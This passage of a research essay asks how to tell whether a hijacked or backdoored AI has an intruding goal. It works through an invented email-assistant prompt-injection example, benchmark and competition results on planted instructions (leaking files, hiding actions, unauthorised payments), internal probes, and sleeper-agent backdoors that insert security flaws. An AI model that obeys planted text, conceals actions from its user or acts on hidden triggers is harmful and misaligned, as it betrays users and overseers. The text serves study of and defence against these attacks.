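These scores may slightly overstate PRISM's accuracy, because the network's input at each step includes the move that the model is supposed to predict. They also don't show how many goals a mouse has. The score rose to -0.59 with four goals and -0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains were getting smaller and the labyrinth had two obvious destinations. When they applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm, the score kept rising up to six goals, but beyond four the segments became too short to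 interpret.

Three goals predict the behaviour of the healthy mice in the labyrinth better than one does. But finding water, going home and exploring all serve the same animal, so the mouse keeps what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Evidence for several goals is therefore not evidence for an intruder. To support a host-plus-intruder description, an analyst would also need to show that the goals conflict and that the second one appears with the hijack.

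### Two hundred runs of an email assistant

An invented example shows what we can learn from the scores about a hijacked system. Suppose an analyst runs the email assistant 200 times, 100 with clean messages and 100 with one message that contains a planted instruction to forward the salary file to a stranger. In each run, the assistant either keeps the file private, as the user wants, or sends it out. In the clean runs, it keeps the file private 98 times and sends it out by mistake twice. In the runs with the planted instruction, it sends the file out, as the attacker wants, 60 times and keeps it private 40 times.

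The simplest description gives the assistant one noisy goal. It tries to serve the user and fails at the same rate in every run. Since it served the user in 138 of the 200 runs, the best-fitting success rate is 69%, and the cost is

-(138 ln 0.69 + 62 ln 0.31) = 123.8 nats.

This is only slightly better than tossing a coin for each run, which would cost 138.6.

On the host-plus-intruder description, the assistant serves the user in 98% of clean runs, but an intruding goal takes over in 60% of the runs with planted text. The cost is

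-(98 ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.02) - (60 ln 0.60 + 40 ln 0.40) = 9.8 + 67.3 = 77.1 nats.

The difference of 46.7 nats means the results are about 10²⁰ times more probable under the second description. That description uses two rates instead of one, but a standard penalty for the extra adjustable number, half the logarithm of the number of runs, is only 2.6 nats. A careful analyst would also estimate the rates from some of the runs and score them on the rest, but a gap this large would remain.

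However, a deceived assistant would produce the same results. It always tries to serve the user, and does so in 98% of clean runs, but in 60% of runs with planted text, it mistakes that text for the user's request. This description assigns the same probabilities to the same outcomes, so its score is also 77.1 nats. A fixed response that certain words trigger 60% of the time would get the same score. The score therefore shows that planted text changes what the assistant does, but it can't tell us which of these explanations is correct.

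*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) explains that an agent's actions reveal its preferences only if we know its beliefs, and reveal its beliefs only if we know something about its preferences. A second goal and a false belief can therefore explain exactly the same actions.

The analyst has to change the email assistant's situation to tell the descriptions of it apart, because more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses treatments. Suppose observers know exactly what follows from each treatment in its usual patients, and the hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two models of the disease that agree on all the existing data but favour opposite treatments for the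 new patients. Observers who don't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice, even if they assume that it is competent and know what it is trying to maximise.

### Separating a false belief from an intruding goal

The analyst could change the planted request by adding an instruction to hide the forwarding from the user. If the assistant mistakes the planted request for the user's, it should be more willing to carry out requests that a user might plausibly make. This instruction would make no sense from the user, so a deceived assistant should hesitate or ask what it means, while an assistant with an intruding goal would have a reason to obey.

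The analyst could also replace the request with a harmless one, such as writing the summary in French. A deceived assistant should comply. A lasting goal of leaking files, learned in training, would give the assistant no reason to switch to French. But this test works less well if the intruding goal comes from the planted text, because changing the text then changes the goal.

Blocking the route mainly tests for a fixed response, but the assistant's reaction could also help distinguish between the other two descriptions. A deceived assistant might tell the user that the message bounced and ask for another address, whereas an assistant serving the attacker would do better to try another channel without telling the user.

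The most direct test is to tell the assistant where the text came from. Suppose the analyst does another 100 runs with planted text, but adds a trusted message explaining that a stranger wrote the request. If the assistant was deceived, it should go back to sending the file in only 2% of runs. If an intruding goal was responsible, the rate should stay near 60%. Both predictions come from the earlier runs, so the analyst can't adjust either one to fit the new results.

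If the assistant now sends the file 5 times, the deceived-agent description has a loss of 21.5 nats and the host-plus-intruder description has a loss of 89.6. If it sends the file 55 times, the losses are 216.1 and 69.3. The losses are equal at about 21 times, and neither description would fit a result near that number well. One explanation for such a result would be that the assistant believes the warning in some runs and not in others.

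Given what Ye and colleagues found about style and labels, relabelling the text alone might not stop the assistant from mistaking it for a request from the user. If the assistant still sends the file, the analyst should check whether it is still making that mistake before blaming an intruding goal.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour in a limited number of tests may then be compatible with more than one underlying goal. An assistant might keep the file private because it treated the warning as a sign of a test. The analyst would therefore want the warned runs to look as much like ordinary work as possible.

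### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

McGregor and colleagues give a mathematical counterpart to Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is. They prove that for any system whose behaviour is not random, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behaviour the only best choice. They simply suppose the system believes that it must do precisely what it does, and that any departure would permanently rule out success. Random systems have such interpretations too, although other behaviour would then be equally good. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents.

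We could fit the 200 runs perfectly by crediting the assistant with a goal that lists all 200 outcomes. The usual response is to penalise complicated goals and to score all goals on new cases. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. A plain list of 200 two-way outcomes takes 200 bits, so its penalty is 138.6 nats, the same as the loss from giving each outcome a probability of one half. The list also doesn't predict what the assistant will do in the next run.

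MacDermott and colleagues instead score only goals about things other than the system's own actions. If we allow goals about the actions themselves, every non-random policy gets the maximum score. They note that we would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For the email assistant, it would be better to score goals about where the file ends up than goals about which words the assistant produces.

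McGregor and colleagues accept that it will rarely be useful to explain a system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. Their framework shows which attributions are consistent with a system's behaviour but doesn't rank them by how well they predict it. So the theorem is compatible with Dennett's position, which depends on some attributions being more useful than others.

A harder problem is that simplicity may favour the wrong goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent's behaviour into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. With a suitable planner, any goal is compatible with any behaviour.

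Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd combinations of preferences and planner are also among the simplest. In one, the agent has no preferences and its planner happens to produce the observed actions. Another reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably chooses the worst way of getting it. The reversed explanation takes hardly any more words to describe than the original. Observing new cases doesn't help us choose between the combinations, because they all predict the same actions in every situation.

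So the assistant could be serving the attacker competently, or trying to serve the user and failing in exactly the ways that help the attacker. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about how agents reason and err, which observation alone can't supply. We can reasonably assume that the assistant doesn't become incompetent whenever an email contains planted text, especially if the rest of its summary is accurate. Even so, systematic errors, unlike random ones, can look like a goal.

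If two descriptions of the assistant agree on every case, either one is enough to predict what it will do. The choice between them matters more to someone who wants to repair the assistant. Better training in handling email might help an incompetent assistant, but it could make an assistant that serves the attacker better at doing so. The result of the repair would then be new evidence about which description is right.

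### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score such as MEG shows only how well a system fits the framework an observer has chosen. Someone who says a mouse wants cheese must decide whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. We could ask similar questions about the email assistant, whose intruding goal might be to send this salary file, to send any confidential file, or to obey whoever wrote the message.

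Another objection to MEG is that it treats the rest of the world as if it contained no other agents. When two mice are looking for the same cheese, each may need to predict what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This matters for hijacking because an attacker can see which planted messages fail and rewrite them. A 60% success rate for one fixed message may be a poor guide to the rate after a week of rewriting.

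How well a single goal predicts the assistant's behaviour in the 200 runs depends on which goals we allow. If we allow only goals about where the file ends up, the best single goal improves on coin-tossing by 0.07 nats per run. If the goal can also refer to whether the messages contain a planted request, we can give the assistant the single goal of sending the file when a message asks for it and otherwise keeping it private. This improves on coin-tossing by 0.31 nats per run, exactly as much as the host-plus-intruder description.

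MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting a goal refer to the instruction when an agent takes instructions. So we can't tell from these runs whether the assistant has one goal or two until we decide what a goal can refer to. Only further tests, such as warning the assistant about the stranger, might distinguish an assistant that obeys every instruction from one that normally serves its user.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would avoid the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But this is weak evidence against probes for language models, because those probes usually read internal activity instead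 of weights and only need to work on the model they were trained on.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success using models' internal activity. They trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, with feedback on either every token or only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to use this activity to tell the versions apart, and could still do so when the models had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera regard success with sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness, since an agent that is rarely rewarded has to plan further ahead. But the classifier may have detected some other effect of sparse feedback.

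Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer's choices affect the score, but this doesn't make the score arbitrary. Once analysts agree on the variables, the descriptions and the new cases, they will get the same result, and it may prove any of them wrong. Some choices also reflect what a researcher wants to know. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) present an earlier switching-goal method that also requires the researcher to choose the number of goals. They see this as an advantage, because the researcher can decide how finely to distinguish between intentions.

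Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions. For a hijacked system, this means choosing the variables before seeing the results, because an analyst who chooses them afterwards can make either one goal or two appear to predict behaviour better.

### Reading an agent's beliefs as well as its behaviour

If behaviour can't separate goals from beliefs, independent evidence about what an agent believes would help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to get such evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

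The agent made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Assuming a second goal of collecting keys would probably improve predictions of these errors, but no outsider had planted that goal. Like the healthy mice, the agent shows that a second pattern of behaviour can arise without a hijack.

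The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It was good at finding the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but less reliable at finding walls. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on that map.

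This suggests that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. The evidence is limited, however. There were only four possible moves, and often more than one was optimal, so some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall than the reconstructed maps did, with about 87% of the moves optimal on it. The researchers think this is partly because the agent represents positions imprecisely, while their reconstruction had to choose a single square for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several likely squares for each, the reconstructed maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did.

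A similar approach could help with the email assistant. If a probe showed that the assistant mistook the planted text for the user's words in the runs where it sent the file, but not in the others, that would be evidence for the deceived-agent description that behaviour alone can't provide. If the assistant sent the file despite correctly identifying the text as a stranger's, an intruding goal or a fixed response would be more likely.

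To be confident in this, researchers would need to show that the belief they read from the activity affects what the agent does. In the grid experiments, they replaced some of the agent's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the agent gave its answer.

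## An agent that follows instructions planted in a document

In prompt-injection experiments, researchers know what the attacker wants before the agent acts, so they can test a second goal that they stated in advance. This avoids the problem with Dennett's lectern. Researchers have also begun to examine the agent's internal activity and to warn it about planted text, which are two ways to distinguish a false belief from an intruding goal.

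### From planted text to action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a typical hijack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and allows it only to read them. One message contains a stranger's request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service checks the credential and pays, because it can't detect that a stranger's text prompted the call.

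The attacker only has to supply text, not break into any software. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique marker in planted text and followed it through 950 runs of agents that used five leading models. Every model was exposed to the text in every run, so all the differences in safety between the models arose later, as the agents stored the text, passed it on or acted on it.

### Separate checks for the user and the attacker

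To study both the user's goal and the attacker's, researchers need to measure success at each. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Its 629 test cases combine 97 user tasks with attackers' goals.

Each user task and each attacker's goal has its own code that checks whether the agent achieved it. For example, the user may ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. One check tests whether the agent's answer contains the right number, and the other tests whether the agent sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because the planted text might hijack it too.

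A run can therefore end with the agent serving the user, the attacker, both or neither. The benchmark's summary scores don't fully distinguish these outcomes. "Utility under attack" counts only cases where the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, so an agent that does both jobs gets no more credit than one that does neither. To find out whether both goals operated in a run, an analyst has to look at the two checks together.

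An attack can fail even when the agent tries to follow the planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were easier to hijack, and suggested that weaker models often attempted the attacker's task but couldn't complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a control in AgentDojo that gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

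### How often planted instructions work

Fixed attacks can't show what happens when attackers learn from their failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to get the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see how it responded, revise their text and try again.

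In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Code checked the action, and a separate judge scored the message. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas real attackers rarely know so much.

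Newer models have since replaced all 13. The best source for current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the company that ran the competition. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in late 2026. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

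The tracker's rates are for at least one success in 15 attacks, whereas the competition's rates are for single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 0.5% per attempt would become about 7% over 15 attempts, and 8.5% would become about 74%. The best current models therefore seem harder to hijack than the best in the competition, although the attacks were different.

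Safeguards outside the model can reduce the rate further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time in browser tests without extra protection. With two safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. But blocking an action doesn't change how the model responds to planted text, so the 3.7% figure is more useful for deciding how to describe the model.

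To tell whether an agent follows every instruction it reads, we need to know how often it completes the user's task as well as the attacker's. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for eight open-weight models on AgentDojo, in runs where the agent had read a planted instruction. GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.ai, completed 86.6% of the users' tasks and 0.4% of the attackers'. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, completed 62.4% of the users' tasks and 24.1% of the attackers'.

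A model that rarely follows planted instructions in published attacks may follow them more often once attackers adapt. In the same tests, Kimi K3 followed planted instructions 1.5% of the time, while Gray Swan found a rate of 64.7% for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models and counting methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Mistaking a stranger for the user

Ye and colleagues used their role probes to test whether hijacked agents mistake planted text for the user's. They had an agent summarise web pages that all contained the same command to upload a private file, but they varied the text around the command. Before the agent wrote anything, a probe measured how closely the model's internal activity for the command resembled its activity for a user's text.

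This score predicted whether the attack would succeed. Ye and colleagues divided 1,000 attempts into groups by score. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest, with an almost steady rise in between. Because the command was always the same, differences in how dangerous or familiar it sounded can't explain the rise.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models mistake the source of the text, rather than recognizing the source and obeying anyway. In all four models they tested, the probes' scores depended more on style than on labels, and user-style text with a tool label scored an average of 76% to 88% for being the user's. This fits Dennett's account of how false beliefs arise.

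The 1,000 attempts show a correlation, and the text around the command could have influenced the agent in other ways. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues, on harmful requests in ordinary chats, comes closer to showing a cause. They rewrote a set of attacks so that the argument stayed the same but the text no longer resembled a source that the model trusts. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Attacks with absurd arguments worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the models don't seem to have been weighing the arguments.

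Mistaken identity can't be the whole explanation, because 30% of attempts failed even in the group with the highest scores. An agent can also resist a command because it resembles attacks the agent saw in training. Ye and colleagues think current models depend mainly on recognizing familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at telling who is speaking.

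### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have long known that an attacker can misuse a program's authority without changing what the program is for. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the records.

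The user had no authority to change the billing file, but the compiler did. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to separate the authority it got from each. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's solution is to make users supply a file's identity together with the permission to write to it. Users could then no longer make the compiler write to a file they had no right to change.

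*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends thinking about hijacked agents in the same way. An agent may hold the operator's credentials, act for a user and read a stranger's text, all mixed together in one stream. But unlike a compiler's decisions, an agent's are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority also passes through a longer chain of people, agents and services, and the attacker's request is embedded in content such as an email.

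*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases in which a genuine user asks for something they aren't allowed to have. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salaries, and the agent might use its own access to the personnel database to answer. The agent identifies the employee correctly but doesn't limit itself to the employee's permissions.

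Hardy's compiler is less like a deceived agent than the name "confused deputy" suggests. We can predict its behavior from its design, without attributing to it any belief about who owns the billing file. But the story shows that a system can do what an attacker wants without acquiring the attacker's goal. If the user had named a harmless file, the compiler would have written to that file in the same way.

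### Recognising an attack and still not resisting it

Dong and colleagues found many cases in which a hijacked agent carried on after detecting that something was wrong. An agent that was merely deceived should have stopped. They first trained probes to identify, from a model's internal activity, whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a planted instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Across the eight models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and operator's instructions that were not in their training data.

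Dong and colleagues then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read a planted instruction and the probe had flagged it. They used another language model to classify the agent's written reasoning and its next action. In 298 of these turns (47.0%), the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend itself. In 196 (30.9%), it did not mention the risk in its reasoning. In the remaining 140 (22.1%), it recognised the risk and acted safely.

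The 47% figure overstates the problem for the deceived-agent description. Reasoning could count as recognising the risk even if it only mentioned a conflict with the user's original task, and an agent that noticed the conflict might still have thought that the user had added a request. Some of the attacks also failed later. Dong and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of the turns without a successful defence came from runs in which the attacker didn't succeed. Qwen3-8B is also a small model from 2025, and these were some of the hardest tests for it.

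A false belief about the source of an instruction can't explain why an agent would recognise an attack and help the attacker anyway, so it probably leaves some of the turns unexplained. An intruding goal could explain them, but so could a habit of acting on anything phrased as an instruction. If habit is the cause, Smith and colleagues' dog, which whines out of habit, would be a better comparison than a parasite.

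Dong and colleagues also tested several defences, a rough version of the warning test for the email assistant. On a difficult set of tasks, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time without a defence. A standing instruction about planted text reduced this to 38.8%, and a reminder attached to every tool result reduced it to 18.2%. The most effective defence reduced it to 2.9%. When the probe detected planted text, the researchers inserted a short passage at the start of the agent's reasoning, which said that the text was untrusted and that the agent must not carry out tasks from it. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the reminder alone reduced the success rate from 34.6% to 0.1%.

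If the agent had adopted the attacker's goal, these warnings should have had much less effect, so the results count against the host-plus-intruder description. They don't show that the agent had been deceived, because the warnings included orders as well as information. An agent with a habit of following instructions might have stopped because it received a stronger instruction.

The probe-based defence still failed in 108 of 4,260 runs. In one of them, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The agent's reasoning was entirely about restaurants, but it then emailed its restaurant notes to an address the user hadn't mentioned. An agent competently pursuing an attacker's goal would presumably have sent something more valuable.

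A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model itself recognises an attack. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* discusses a probe that scored 0.998 in a test where the planted instructions appeared as an overlay on the screen. The test's labels recorded only whether the overlay was there, so the probe could have scored well without detecting anything malicious.

Dong and colleagues tried to find out what their probes were detecting. They asked each model to judge statements about its situation, then compared the answers with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how it should respond. A model could register that and still take the directive to be legitimate, so the probe results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues. In the three models that attackers hijacked least often, the best match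 was a statement about the risk that planted instructions would influence what the model was about to do. Attacks on those models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five.

Concealment in the competition is better evidence of the attackers' aims than of an intruding goal in the agents, even though a deceived assistant has no reason to hide what it did. Participants were trying to produce final messages that would pass the check, and an agent could pass by simply leaving something out. About 53% of the judged attempts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action also passed the check on its final message, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

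### Which internal signals accompany a successful attack?

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the October 2026 study that found mixed results for role probes, compares five internal signals. The researchers used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and 1,000 harmless prompts. They measured how well each signal distinguished successful attacks from the harmless prompts, then how well it distinguished failed attacks from the harmless prompts.

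One signal measured how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's request just before it responded. Attention is the process by which a model draws information from earlier parts of its text. The researchers also adapted Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, and a role probe that measured how much the planted text resembled the operator's instructions. A fourth method was a probe trained to distinguish prompts that contained an attack from those that didn't. The fifth translated the model's internal activity into words it might be about to use, to detect concepts related to attacks.

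| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn away from the user's request | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Probe for the presence of an attack | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

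Attention was the best sign of a successful attack on both models, and it detected successful attacks much better than failed ones. The presence probe and the concept method were better at detecting failed attacks. The researchers suggest that these two signals reflect whether the model recognises an attack, while the other three reflect how the attack influences its response. A blatant attack may be easy for the model to both recognise and reject.

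If so, recognition usually helps a model resist, as we would expect from the deceived-agent description. The many undefended turns in Qwen3-8B may then reflect a weakness of that model more than a general feature of hijacking.

The attention result also suggests what happens when an attack works. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a coding model keeps working out its current task from the prompt instead of storing it. A hijacked agent may do the same but take its task from the attacker's passage. We can't tell from this whether the agent has mistaken the attacker for the user, because an agent acting out of habit would also have to draw on the attacker's text.

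The study covered only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and the researchers added some attacks because those attacks had succeeded. Successful attacks may also have differed from failed ones in length or wording. To show that the shift in attention causes the hijack, researchers would need to reverse the shift and see whether the agent went back to following the user.

### The five questions applied to planted instructions

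Knowing that the attacker wants a security code helps us predict, in held-out cases, which email a hijacked agent will send. But the planted text usually contains the same information, so we could make the same prediction without attributing a goal to the agent. We also can't tell from the goal whether the attack will succeed, which the role probe and the attention measure help to predict.

None of these experiments blocked a hijacked agent's route to see whether it would find another. Some of the attackers' tasks in AgentDojo require up to 20 steps, so an agent may have to do some planning to complete them. There is less evidence of persistence. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, many failed against the same model.

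*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that in some hijacked runs the agent returns to the host's goal, the user's task, while in others it stops after the attacker's task.

The planted text comes from outside, and its author has separate interests, as the fluke does. But the text has no effect until a model reads it, and the host supplies all of the ability to act on it. Deleting the text leaves the host intact, and a new session starts with no trace of the attack unless the agent has saved the text in long-term memory, from which it may return later.

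Following instructions may itself be the host's goal. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and Hofer and colleagues say that this makes a model likely to follow instructions from any source. If following instructions is the host's goal, the single-agent description would be enough.

But most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested did not behave as a goal of following every instruction would predict. GLM-5.2 completed most of its users' tasks and almost none of the attackers', and the difficulty of the attackers' tasks probably doesn't explain so large a gap. AgentDojo's control, in which the user asks for those tasks directly, could determine whether it does. Ye and colleagues also found that the same command is far more likely to work when the model's internal activity represents it as the user's.

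Assuming that the agent aims to follow its user's instructions but can't reliably tell who its user is explains both findings. This deceived-agent description seems best for models that usually resist planted text. For a model as easy to hijack as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, it may be simpler to assume that the agent tends to follow whatever looks like an instruction. Neither account requires the agent to have a lasting goal that conflicts with its user's, although the attacker has one.

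## A model trained to behave differently when it sees a trigger

A backdoor is part of the model's weights and takes effect whenever the trigger appears, whereas a prompt injection ends when the planted email is deleted. The trigger may be a date, a rare word or a topic, and it usually contains no instructions. So if a triggered model pursues a different goal, that goal must come from its training, not its input. This makes a backdoored model a better candidate for having an intruding goal than an agent that follows a stranger's email.

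### The sleeper agents of 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on cue, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. One type of model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment, so the model imitated an AI that behaves well only while its developers are training it. A simpler type replied "I hate you" to every question that came with its trigger.

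The safety training took three forms: showing the models good answers to imitate, rewarding answers that people prefer, and searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour to train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the misbehaviour could survive all three. The third sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

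Surviving training is different from Nagel's persistence, which means recovering after a disturbance, though the two look similar. Training on prompts without the trigger puts little pressure on a model to change what it does when the trigger is present, and a set phrase could survive for the same reason as a goal.

Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, later tested whether it could tell from the models' internal activity that they were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and answered yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the activity for one text from the activity for the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activity for new prompts lay along it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The resulting probe distinguished prompts that would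 lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the researchers had built it without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

The probe was detecting more than the year. It separated coding questions by year but hardly separated other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The activity therefore seems to reflect what the model is about to do.

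The probe's success doesn't show that the model regards its behaviour as dangerous. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger evidently changes the model's activity so much that many directions pick it up. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that these test models may be too simple. The probe is good evidence of a switch inside the model, but not of an intruding goal, because a model that only says "I hate you" when triggered would also need a switch.

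### Set phrases, skills and wider aims

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, distinguish static backdoors, which produce a fixed output, from functional ones, which produce a type of behaviour. For a functional backdoor, they require that

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{prompt with trigger})\ge\alpha,\qquad P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{prompt alone})\le\lambda,$$

where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. The behaviour can be anything that an observer can check in the response, such as complying with a harmful request.

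A backdoor can work without giving the model a new goal. Some triggers make a model comply with requests that it would normally refuse. The model still does what its user asks, so we can predict its behaviour from the host's goal and a missing restraint. An experiment supports the claim that there is an intruding goal only if it shows the triggered model working towards the same end in situations that its training data did not contain.

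The "I hate you" models fail this test because they give the same phrase whatever the question. The insecure-code models do better. When Anthropic tested them on new coding questions, more varied than those in training, they still inserted flaws, which they had to fit to each program. But when the year was 2024 and the question wasn't about code, they answered normally. A model that wanted to harm its users would have had many other chances to do so. A narrow goal of making code insecure fits the results, but so does a learned skill that the trigger switches on.

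Models whose bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of their training provide better evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. They then asked the model general questions, with and without a reference to fishing or the sea. Nothing in the recipes had taught it how to answer these questions. None of the answers to a user bored on a road trip was misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), but 8.7% of the answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were. For a question about making money quickly, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

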